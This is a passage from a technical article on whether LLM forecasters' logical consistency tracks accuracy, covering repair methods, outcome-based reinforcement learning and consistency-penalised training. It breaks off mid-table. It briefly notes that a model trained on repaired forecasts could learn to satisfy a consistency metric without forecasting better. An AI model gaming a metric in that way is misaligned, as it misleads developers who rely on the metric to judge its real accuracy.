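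Suppose r(C,M) is 0.7 on market questions (an invented number). The partial correlation is then 0.39 under the arbitrage metric, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, and 0.78 under the frequentist metric, with an interval that excludes zero. Even 0.78 wouldn't rule out capability as the cause, because one exam measures capability imperfectly.

Differences in training cutoffs also complicate the comparison. All the questions resolved after every model's cutoff, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data, but models with later cutoffs had been trained on more recent news. Paleka and colleagues note that a stronger model can therefore have a worse Brier score than a weaker one. The cutoff matters much less for consistency, since a model doesn't need recent news to give an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%. Differences in cutoff would weaken the measured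 correlation if they were unrelated to consistency, but would inflate it if the more consistent models tended to have later cutoffs.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The forecasting company FutureSearch found a similar pattern with newer models. It compared nine forecasting agents on its own benchmark, BTF-3, and measured how many percentage points their forecasts would have to move, on average, to become consistent. The most consistent agent, which used Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, which used Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy, which compares only the order of the agents, was 0.85. With nine agents, Fisher's method gives a rough interval of 0.4 to 0.97.

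FutureSearch argues that if each forecast is reasonable by itself, consistency is most of what remains to get right. That seems too strong, because forecasts that look reasonable can be perfectly consistent and still share a mistake. General capability could also explain which agents did best and worst, because Opus is the more powerful of the two Anthropic product lines.

Despite this pattern across models, recent forecasters can still be far from consistent. The average squared negation gap that Yuan and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 with web search corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 points. (This is the root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.) For partitions, the total typically missed 100% by about 47 points.

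These are sizes of violations, so we can't compare them directly with the 2024 failure rates. But we can compare the negation gaps, because the arbitrage metric is never smaller than the squared gap. On market questions, o1-mini's average arbitrage metric was 0.07, so its average squared gap was at most about 0.075 after allowing for rounding, while GPT-5.1's average squared gap was 0.077.

GPT-5.1 was therefore no more consistent than o1-mini by this measure, even with search and a year of further development. However, the questions were different, and search may have made consistency harder because the forecaster researched each question separately and could find different articles for an event and its negation.

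*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results from tests on 1,367 prediction-market events, listing "consistent prediction confidence" among the models' strengths. However, a model in these tests receives the same articles for every question about an event, along with the latest market prices. Traders have already removed many of the inconsistencies from those prices, so a model that stays close to them will look consistent without working out the logical relations itself.

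### Evidence from people

Psychologists studied this relationship in people before language models could forecast. In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues published a method called coherence weighting. They asked people for extra probabilities on related statements and adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent. They then combined the answers, giving more weight to people whose original answers were more consistent. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. The weighting can only help if more consistent people tend to be more accurate, but part of the gain may have come from the adjustment.

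In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked intelligence analysts to judge the probabilities of competing hypotheses from a set of evidence. Some of the analysts had just learned a standard method for doing this, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Those who hadn't were slightly more accurate and slightly more consistent. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the mean absolute error by 61%. Averaging alone usually improves accuracy, so the adjustment accounts for only part of this reduction.

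Both studies support a link between consistency and accuracy across people. They are less informative about language models, which can share training data and mistaken beliefs, because averaging can't remove an error that all the models share.

### Does a model err more where it contradicts itself?

In one sense, inconsistency must predict error, because at least one of two contradictory forecasts is wrong. It is harder to say whether larger inconsistencies also predict the errors that a consistency check can't detect because they affect both forecasts equally.

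More consistent forecasters may be more accurate, because a model that knows little about a subject may give answers that are both unstable and badly wrong. But a model with a firm false belief will give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Paleka and colleagues cite work by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA may be an unusually hard case for linking consistency to accuracy, since its questions are meant to catch models repeating falsehoods that many people believe.

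Yuan and colleagues report forecasting results separately for 243 market questions, which came from prediction platforms, and 1,344 dataset questions, which came from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics and share prices. All the numbers below are for the original GPT-5.1 forecasts.

| | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.158 |
| Typical negation gap | 28 points | 13 points |
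| Typical error in a partition's total | 35 points | 57 points |
| Average violation between neighbours in a chain | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |

The model's forecasts for questions and their negations were much less consistent on market questions than on dataset questions, but its Brier score was better on market questions. Violations on partitions were larger on dataset questions, where the Brier score was worse. We can't conclude much from two groups that differ in so many ways. The outcomes in one group may be harder to predict, and even a perfect forecaster scores worse on events with probabilities near 50%.

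Comparing individual questions would be more useful, but it could also mislead. The frequentist metric is based on an ideal simulator that runs an accurate model of the world 400 times. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the simulator's typical negation gap is 3.5 points and its expected Brier score is about 0.25. At 95%, these fall to 1.5 points and 0.05. Larger gaps would therefore go with worse Brier scores, even though the simulator's only errors come from sampling noise. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing questions with similar forecasts.

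If the researcher uses the same forecast to measure both the gap and the error, random variation in that forecast can also make the two correlate. An unlucky run that gives 80% instead of 60% increases the gap, and if the event doesn't happen, it also increases the squared error. To avoid this, the researcher could ask the original question again and score only the new answer. If large gaps still predicted large errors, that would indicate that the model knows less about those questions and didn't just have an unlucky first run.

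## Does repairing forecasts without training improve them?

The simplest way to make a forecaster more consistent is to adjust its answers without training the model. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program called ArbitrageForecaster to do this and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The repaired forecasts were much more consistent on the checks used to repair them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate on resolved questions.

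### How ArbitrageForecaster works

The program is a layer around an ordinary forecaster, the base forecaster. When it receives a question, it takes four steps:

1. It generates the related questions that a check needs, such as the negation.
2. It asks the base forecaster each question separately.
3. It calculates the prices at which a bettor's guaranteed profit is largest, as for the arbitrage metric.
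4. It returns the new price of the original question and discards the others.

For example, if the base forecaster gives 70% to an event and 50% to its negation, the program returns 60%, the average of 70% and 50% in log-odds.

The program applies multiple checks one after another, starting each from the last repaired forecast. Giving that forecast the same weight as a new one would give later checks too much influence. For example, the base forecaster might give 50% to the original question, 50% to its negation and 80% to a paraphrase. The negation check would leave the forecast at 50%, and an equal average with the paraphrase would then raise it to 67%. The paraphrase would therefore count as much as the other two forecasts together.

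The program therefore gives the original question a weight, which starts at 1 and grows by n − 1 after each check with n questions. In this example, the weight is 2 at the paraphrase check. All three forecasts then count equally, and the result is 61%.

### Why the repaired forecasts can still be inconsistent

The repaired forecaster can still fail the check, because it builds a new question tuple for every question it receives. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of paraphrases. The base forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase, and 70% to the paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program repairs the first forecast by combining 50% and 60%, and the second by combining 60% and 70%. The results are 55% and 65%, which are still 10 points apart.

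One remedy is recursion, in which the repaired forecaster becomes the base forecaster for another round. The table continues the example, assuming that every later paraphrase also gets 70%.

| Wording | Base forecast | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| Paraphrase of the paraphrase | 70% | 70% | 70% |

For paraphrases, the forecast after r rounds is a weighted average of the base forecasts along the chain:

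log-odds Fᵣ(P) = (1/2ʳ) Σ C(r, i) × log-odds F(Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the question after i paraphrases, and C(r, i) is the binomial coefficient. With four rounds, the weights are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16.

Paleka and colleagues prove that if the repaired forecasts settle on values strictly between 0 and 1, the violation goes to zero. The bettor's profit in each round is the difference in log score between that round's forecasts and the next, so it falls to zero as the forecasts settle. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that they settle on a better answer. In the example, they settle on 70%, and the wordings come to agree because the forecast for the original wording gets less weight in each round.

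Negation should be easier, since negating a question twice gives roughly the original question. If the base forecaster gave the same probability for the original and its double negation, each repair would use the same two forecasts, and one round would remove the whole violation.

### The cost of recursion

Repairing one question with all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model, 21 to produce forecasts and 28 to generate questions. Each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49, because every forecast in the outer round needs its own repair. Paleka and colleagues estimate that one round with GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.02 per question, and that four rounds, which require nearly 5.8 million calls, cost about $2,500.

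They therefore tried only four set-ups: negation, paraphrase, both in turn, and expected evidence. The first three used up to four rounds of recursion. Recursion can't be used for expected evidence because it would produce questions of the form "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in probability theory. Instead, the program applied this check up to four times in a row, with a new question Q each time.

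### Violations fell on the checks used for repair

These results are for questions written from news articles. Each cell gives the average arbitrage metric, followed by the share of tuples that failed.

| Rounds of repair | Negation check, negation repair | Paraphrase check, paraphrase repair | Negation check, both repairs | Paraphrase check, both repairs | Expected evidence check, expected evidence repair |
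|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 (43%) | 0.013 (27%) | 0.036 (43%) | 0.013 (27%) | 0.015 (27%) |
| One | 0.012 (33%) | 0.006 (22%) | 0.014 (30%) | 0.006 (17%) | 0.008 (22%) |
| Two | 0.007 (22%) | 0.004 (11%) | 0.007 (18%) | 0.003 (7%) | 0.007 (19%) |
| Three | 0.004 (11%) | 0.002 (6%) | 0.004 (9%) | 0.002 (2%) | 0.007 (16%) |
| Four | 0.004 (9%) | 0.002 (3%) | 0.003 (6%) | 0.001 (2%) | 0.007 (20%) |

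Four rounds cut the average negation violation by almost 90%. After one round, a third of the negation tuples still failed, so the base forecaster must often have answered a double negation differently from the original question. Using the negation and paraphrase checks together worked about as well on each as using that check alone.

The expected evidence check improved least. Paleka and colleagues had expected this kind of repair to work best on symmetrical checks whose questions follow directly from the original. An expected evidence tuple needs a second event, and the test used different events from the repair.

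### Other checks moved in both directions

The next table shows the average arbitrage metric on all ten checks after four rounds. Bold numbers mark the checks that the program used for the repair, and the rest were held out.

| Check | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Both | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | **0.004** | 0.024 | **0.003** | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | **0.002** | **0.001** | 0.005 |
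| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Chained conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | **0.007** |
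| All ten | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

Negation repair made the forecaster less consistent overall. Average violations on the "but" and conditional checks doubled, and failures on the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%.

One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini misread the negations of compound questions, though this is conjecture. In the earlier example of the two AI laws, there was a 40% chance of the American law, a 30% chance of both laws, and a 30% chance of neither. The correct forecast for "not both" is therefore 70%. If the model read "not both" as "neither", it would answer 30%, which implies a 70% chance of both. The program would then combine this with the direct forecast of 30% and return 50% for both laws, which is more than the 40% for the American law alone.

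The expected evidence repair did much better than the general conclusion suggests, lowering average violations on all nine held-out checks, but its failure rates were less favourable. Negation failures rose from 43% to 53% while the average violation fell, so the repair must have shrunk some large violations and pushed other tuples just over the threshold. Paleka and colleagues had predicted that this repair would improve both consistency and accuracy across the board, and they judged the evidence for that unclear.

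### Accuracy on resolved questions

The Brier scores below are for original questions only.

| Repair | No repair | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Both | 0.185 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.173 |

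Two repairs improved the score by 5% to 8%, while negation repair made it 9% to 10% worse. Almost all of the change came in the first round, except when the program combined negation and paraphrase.

The table has no margins of error, but they can be estimated roughly. If a repair typically moves forecasts by 10 percentage points, the difference between two Brier scores on the same questions has a standard error of about 0.003 with 1,000 questions and 0.006 with 200. The changes of 0.01 to 0.02 could therefore be real. The four rounds reuse many of the same forecasts, so they don't count as four independent confirmations.

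### Why didn't accuracy improve reliably?

The guaranteed gains were small. GPT-4o-mini's average arbitrage metric on paraphrases was 0.013, so its average squared gap was at most 0.013. If the repair simply averaged two equally accurate forecasts, it would improve the Brier score by a quarter of the squared gap, or at most about 0.003. But the score improved by 0.009 in the first round. Chance may explain the difference, or the paraphrased questions may have been easier for the model to answer.

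For negation, the theory explains the loss fairly well, because the guaranteed improvement can come entirely from the negation's forecast. If we again treat the repair as an ordinary average, the worsening from 0.185 to 0.204 implies that the forecasts for the negations had a Brier score between 0.22 and 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%. Averaging them in would worsen the original forecasts even as the average score over both questions improved. Anyone could test this by scoring the negations directly, since their outcomes follow from those of the original questions.

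It is less certain why the model would do so badly on negations. It may have misread them, or it may have the tendency towards low probabilities discussed earlier, which could help on the original news questions but would hurt on their negations. Paraphrasing a question wouldn't reveal this tendency, so paraphrase repair would preserve any advantage it gives on the original questions.

Errors that the forecasts share limit every kind of repair. After four rounds, paraphrase violations had almost disappeared, but the Brier score was still 0.175. The remaining error comes from both unavoidable uncertainty about the events and mistakes the model makes however a question is worded, and these results don't show how much each contributes.

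Some contradictions also persist when a model answers the same prompt again. *Dutch Books for Language Models* tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on questions about stock returns. Ninety-five percent of its answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging the runs made the forecasts only modestly more consistent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the inconsistency without any repair.

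A stronger base forecaster might benefit more from repair. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024 and had no web search. This is also conjecture, but in tests by Yuan and colleagues, projection slightly improved the accuracy of a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with search, though averaging ten runs improved it more.

Finally, the program used only three of the ten checks, and never more than two together. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing a few checks at random for each question, to cover more of them with less computation. More checks may help, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it, because repairing with both negation and paraphrase made the forecasts less accurate than repairing with paraphrase alone.

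Four applications of expected evidence use 13 forecasts for each original question, so some of the gain may come from consulting the model more often, regardless of the constraint that connects the answers. Paleka and colleagues propose comparing the method with a model that considers the same related questions in its reasoning before it answers. Averaging 13 forecasts for the original question would be another useful control.

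### Training a model on its own repaired forecasts

Paleka and colleagues also suggest using the repaired forecasts as training data. The model would learn to give the repaired probability directly, in one call, without generating related questions. Developers could then repair the new model's forecasts and train it again. By the estimate above, repairing 10,000 training questions with all ten checks would cost about $200 for one round, but $25 million for four rounds.

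They compare this to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero uses its neural network to search through possible moves, then trains the network to choose the moves that the search favoured. An important difference is that AlphaZero's training also uses the result of each game, which tests its judgements, while repair adds no information about outcomes. A mistake that affects all of the related forecasts would therefore become part of the training target.

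For GPT-4o-mini, whether training on repaired forecasts helped would depend on the check used to repair them. A model that learned to reproduce the negation-repaired forecasts perfectly would worsen its Brier score from 0.185 to between 0.201 and 0.204, while one that did the same with expected-evidence repair would improve it to about 0.172. Violations of the check used in training fell in both cases, so developers couldn't use them to tell the cases apart. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy a consistency metric without forecasting any better.

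No one seems to have published a test of this proposal as of late 2026, although a small experiment could easily have gone unnoticed. The most similar methods train on something else. Yuan and colleagues train a second model on known outcomes with a consistency penalty, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* applies an arbitrage penalty during training and measures accuracy on facts.

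## Does training on outcomes alone make a forecaster more consistent?

We can also test whether improving a forecaster's accuracy makes it more consistent. If it does, training a model only on how questions resolved should reduce its consistency violations, even though the training never compares its forecasts on related questions.

Near-perfect accuracy would guarantee near-perfect consistency. If the forecasts for an event and its negation are each within 5 percentage points of the truth, their sum must be within 10 points of 100%. Real forecasters are much less accurate than that, so their accuracy guarantees little about their consistency. The most useful evidence comes from OpenForecaster-8B, a small model from 2025. Training on outcomes made it more consistent on most checks, but less consistent on negation.

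### Learning from resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated questions. Each prompt contained a question and news headlines from before a chosen date. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, each with reasoning and a probability p. Each answer received a reward of −(p − y)², the negative Brier score, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

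In one version of the method, the algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Training makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. For example, suppose the model gives four forecasts for an event with a true probability of 30%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage |
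|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Any single outcome favours the most extreme forecast on the correct side. The training favours forecasts near 30% only on average, over many questions.

A small change to the algorithm can spoil this. The standard version of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the true probability is 90% and the model gives two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores slightly better nine times in ten and much worse the other time, so the 90% forecast has the higher average reward. After the division, the better-scoring forecast always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between them, so the 100% forecast has the higher average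 advantage.

Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. But some answers then mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish, so they added penalties for such text.

The best forecasts combined seven runs of a trained model. On 1,265 later questions, the Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices. Combining runs helps even without training, but a single run of the model trained on 10,000 questions already scored 0.199.

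Larger models have improved too. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Thinking Machines, 2026). The model's accuracy rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a rescaled log score, where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That put it slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. But the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have learned something about the test period from later events.

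A training recipe from the same site, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, avoids this problem by testing only on events that first appeared after the training events had closed. The Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 0.200 to 0.171, and that of GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153. (About a fifth of GLM's gain came from giving fewer malformed answers, which earn no reward.)

This recipe's data also include an example of how outcome training could teach consistency indirectly. A football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid produced three questions, one for each team winning and one for a tie, and exactly one of them resolves yes. By de Finetti's theorem, if the three forecasts don't add up to 100%, some other set that adds up to 100% would score better whatever the result. Training on all three outcomes therefore favours a total of 100%, even though the reward is calculated without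 comparing the forecasts. Training doesn't favour consistency in this way if the related questions are missing from the data.

### How OpenForecaster-8B learned to forecast

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They wanted it to answer open-ended questions, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine, as well as yes/no questions.

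A language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. A second model discarded bad questions and removed clues to the answers. Before the clues were removed, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training on questions with clues made the forecaster worse. The final training set had 52,183 open-ended questions, followed by about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

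For an open-ended question, the model names one answer and gives a probability q that it is right. The reward is

2 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong

The reward combines a Brier-type score with a bonus of 1 for a correct answer. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, it encourages guessing without encouraging the model to misreport that confidence. Without the bonus, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, barely more than "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A model trained without the bonus gave that response about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% with the bonus. For yes/no questions, the reward was the negative Brier score.

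On 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B was right 33% of the time and had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it did better than Qwen3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but considerably worse than gpt-oss-120b.

The few yes/no questions in the training data may have had a disproportionate effect. In a separate experiment, training only on 20,000 open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on Metaculus questions. The consistency checks use only yes/no questions.

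### The ten checks before and after training

Chandak and colleagues tested both models on the benchmark of questions that resolve by 2028, without giving them any news articles. The table shows the average violations, so lower numbers are better.

| Check | Change, arbitrage metric | Change, frequentist metric | Arbitrage metric, before and after | Frequentist metric, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
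| Negation | +46% | +37% | 0.043 to 0.063 | 0.198 to 0.271 |
| Paraphrase | −33% | −17% | 0.030 to 0.020 | 0.157 to 0.131 |
| Consequence | −67% | −39% | 0.010 to 0.003 | 0.048 to 0.029 |
| And | −75% | −42% | 0.016 to 0.004 | 0.063 to 0.037 |
| Or | −12% | +28% | 0.022 to 0.019 | 0.094 to 0.120 |
| And-or | −25% | −9% | 0.033 to 0.025 | 0.205 to 0.187 |
| But | −31% | −14% | 0.040 to 0.027 | 0.234 to 0.202 |
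| Conditional | −15% | −2% | 0.039 to 0.033 | 0.227 to 0.222 |
| Chained conditional | −3% | +1% | 0.036 to 0.035 | 0.256 to 0.258 |
| Expected evidence | −18% | −19% | 0.041 to 0.034 | 0.240 to 0.195 |
| All ten | −15% | −4% | 0.031 to 0.026 | 0.172 to 0.165 |

The improvements in the ten rows average 15% and 4%, and *OpenForecaster*, the team's own post, gives the same figures. The paper's main text, however, reports overall improvements of 44% and 19%.

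Negation had a large effect on these averages. Without it, arbitrage violations would have fallen by 25% and frequentist violations by 9%. For forecasts near 50%, the frequentist averages for negation correspond to gaps of about 14 points before training and 19 points after, both well above the failure threshold of about 9 points.

The results weakly support the idea that outcome training can improve consistency. They come from one model before and after one training run, without margins of error, so changes of 2% or 3% mean little. The model became more accurate on other questions, which resolved within months, but the benchmark has no outcomes yet, so we don't know whether the model's forecasts for 2028 became more accurate as they became more consistent.

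### Why did negation get worse?

Improving a model's accuracy can create a negation violation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 40%, and the model gives 60% to the event and 40% to its negation. The forecasts are consistent, but both are 20 points off. If training corrects the first forecast to 40% and leaves the second alone, the two add up to 80% instead of 100%. The training questions described by Chandak and colleagues were not paired with their negations, so the reward did not encourage the model to correct both forecasts together.

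The model may also have learned to give lower probabilities in general. It was right on only about a third of the open-ended test questions, so calibrated probabilities for its answers had to be fairly low on average. In one example, its confidence in a wrong answer fell from 85% to 60% and then 30% during training. This tendency could have carried over to yes/no questions. The next table shows what would happen if training multiplied every forecast by 0.7.

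| Check | Forecasts before | Gap before | Forecasts after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50% and 60% | 10 points | 35% and 42% | 7 points |
| Consequence | 60%, then 50% | 10 points | 42%, then 35% | 7 points |
| And-or | 40% + 60% against 80% + 30% | 10 points | 28% + 42% against 56% + 21% | 7 points |
| Conditional | 0.4 × 0.5 against 0.30 | 10 points | 0.28 × 0.35 against 0.21 | 11 points |
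| Negation | 50% + 60% | 10 points | 35% + 42% | 23 points |

As in the real results, most checks improve, the conditional check barely changes, and negation gets much worse. But this explanation doesn't account for the 28% rise in frequentist violations on the "or" check, and I'd treat it as a conjecture.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such a shift in another model, gpt-oss-120b. After training on 7,076 questions from news events, of which 27% resolved yes, the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model. That helps on questions that mostly resolve no, but it would hurt on their negations.

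Another possibility is that Qwen3-8B's forecasts stayed close to 50% before training, which made the negation check easy to pass, and that training moved them further from 50%. This explanation fits less well, because more extreme forecasts should also have differed more between paraphrases of the same question, but paraphrase violations fell by a third.

The two explanations are easy to tell apart. If the model learned to answer low, the probabilities in most of its negation pairs should add up to less than 100%. If it only became more decisive, some totals should be above 100% and others below. The metrics don't show which side of 100% the totals fall on, but the model is public, so anyone could check.

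In this case, a developer who used only the negation check as a proxy for accuracy would have kept the less accurate model. That check is appealing because negations are easy to generate and rarely flawed. Relying on the "and" check would have led the developer to the right model, but also to greatly overestimate the general gain in consistency. Outcome training could also include each question's negation, labeled with the opposite answer. This needs no new outcomes, and exactly half of the training questions would then resolve yes.

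### When scoring-rule rewards harm calibration

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) argue in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that training on outcomes can damage calibration in practice, though it may seem safer than training on consistency because a proper score gives the true probability the best average reward. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen.) They trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games, and when they rewarded forecasts against the result of the game, training failed for two reasons.

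A single result is noisy. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning, and we compare forecasts of 70% and 80%.

| | Team wins (70% of the time) | Team loses (30% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 70% minus reward for 80% | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.01 |

The wrong forecast scores better in 70% of cases. The difference between the two forecasts' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09, nine times its average, so it takes more than 80 independent results for the right forecast's average advantage to equal its standard error. Two plays from the same game aren't independent, because they share a result.

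The other reason was that the updates that adjusted the final probability also changed the reasoning before it, and the model's arguments became incoherent.

Singh and colleagues fixed the first problem by replacing the result with the share of past teams that won from a similar position. If that share is 70%, the better forecast earns 0.01 more every time, rather than only on average. They fixed the second by having the model answer without reasoning, or by excluding the reasoning from the training updates. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market.

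This remedy needs many similar past cases, which exist for football but not for most political questions. A simple statistical estimator also matched the model's Brier score, so the model may have learned little more than historical win rates.

The harm can be avoided. In 2026 experiments, Turtel and colleagues used five proper scores as rewards, without the division by the standard deviation. All five reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, across ten bands of forecasts, between the forecasts in a band and the share of those events that happened. The table shows three of the trained models on 965 test questions. The last column gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

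| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-120b | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Trained on the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Trained on a score that emphasises forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Always answers 27% | 0.204 | 0.015 | 0.500 |

I calculated the last row by giving every test question the same probability, 28.5%, which is the share that resolved yes. This forecast has the lowest calibration error in the table, although it doesn't distinguish between events. A forecaster can therefore improve its calibration just by learning how often questions resolve yes. The trained models learned more than that, since they also became slightly better at ranking events.

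The choice of reward may also affect consistency. Turtel and colleagues estimated that the model trained on the log score had the least random noise in its forecasts of all the trained models. Independent noise widens negation gaps, so this model might be more consistent than the one trained on the Brier score, even though their Brier scores are almost the same.

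## What happens when a model is trained on consistency violations?

Developers can also include consistency in the training objective. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues used a loss that penalises inconsistent forecasts as well as inaccurate ones. They used it to train a second model that sees all the related forecasts at once and revises them, rather than to train the forecaster itself. Violations fell by 82–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9%.

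### A second model revises the forecasts

The method handles each original question in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, writes a set of logically related questions. Together with the original question, they form a cluster.
2. GPT-5.1, with web search, answers every question in the cluster separately. Each answer includes a probability and a reasoning trace, which here means a short explanation with reasons for and against.
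3. The second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and traces in the cluster and gives a new probability for each question.

Only the model in the third step learns anything. Anyone who asks GPT-5.1 directly will get the same contradictions after the training as before.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that Alibaba released in April 2026. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own parameters fixed. The model writes no reasoning of its own. It gets a separate prompt for each question, and its forecast comes from the probabilities it assigns to the "yes" and "no" tokens.

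Every prompt for a cluster contains GPT-5.1's forecasts and traces for the whole cluster, but none contains the second model's revised forecasts. The second model therefore can't adjust its last answer to fit its earlier ones, and has to learn to reach compatible conclusions from the same evidence.

### What a cluster contains

Suppose the original question is whether candidate A will win a three-way election. The cluster could contain four more questions:

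- the negation (A does not win);
- the two other members of the partition (B wins, C wins);
- a question that forms a nested chain with the original (A wins by at least 5 points).

The average test cluster had 7.2 questions, including the original. Nearly all of the 1,587 test clusters had a valid negation and a valid chain, but only 369 had a valid partition, so the partition results are based on far fewer cases. Most of the generated questions probably belonged to chains.

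A language model screened the generated questions. The researchers checked 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no mistakes.

### The three parts of the loss

Training minimises a weighted sum:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × proximity + 0.33 × consistency

The Brier score covers only the original questions, whose outcomes are known. Proximity is the average squared difference between the revised forecasts and GPT-5.1's first forecasts, over all questions. Consistency is the average penalty over all constraints. As described earlier, the penalty is the squared gap for negations and partitions, and five times the hinge penalty for chains.

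The three parts of the loss have almost equal weights but unequal influence on a given forecast. In a cluster of seven questions, the Brier score depends only on the forecast for the original question, while proximity is an average over all seven. For the original question, the pull towards the outcome is therefore about seven times as strong as the pull towards the first forecast. For example, if GPT-5.1 first gives 50% to a type of event that happens 70% of the time, the best revised forecast under this loss is about 67%, ignoring the consistency penalty.

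The generated questions have no outcomes in the training data. The outcome of a negation follows from that of the original question, but the researchers used this only for testing. Training therefore adjusts the forecasts for generated questions using only the first forecasts and the constraints. Without the proximity term, the model could satisfy a negation constraint by changing the negation's forecast to match any forecast for the original, however far that was from GPT-5.1's answer.

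### The loss for one cluster

The election cluster makes a convenient example. The numbers are invented.

| Question | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A wins (original) | 60% | 65% |
| A does not win | 50% | 40% |
| B wins | 40% | 25% |
| C wins | 20% | 15% |
| A wins by at least 5 points | 65% | 55% |

The first forecasts break all three constraints. The probabilities of A winning and not winning add up to 110%, the probabilities for the three candidates add up to 120%, and A is given a higher probability of winning by at least 5 points than of winning at all. The next table compares the loss for the two sets of forecasts if A wins.

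| Part of the loss | First forecasts | Revised forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.160 | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 |
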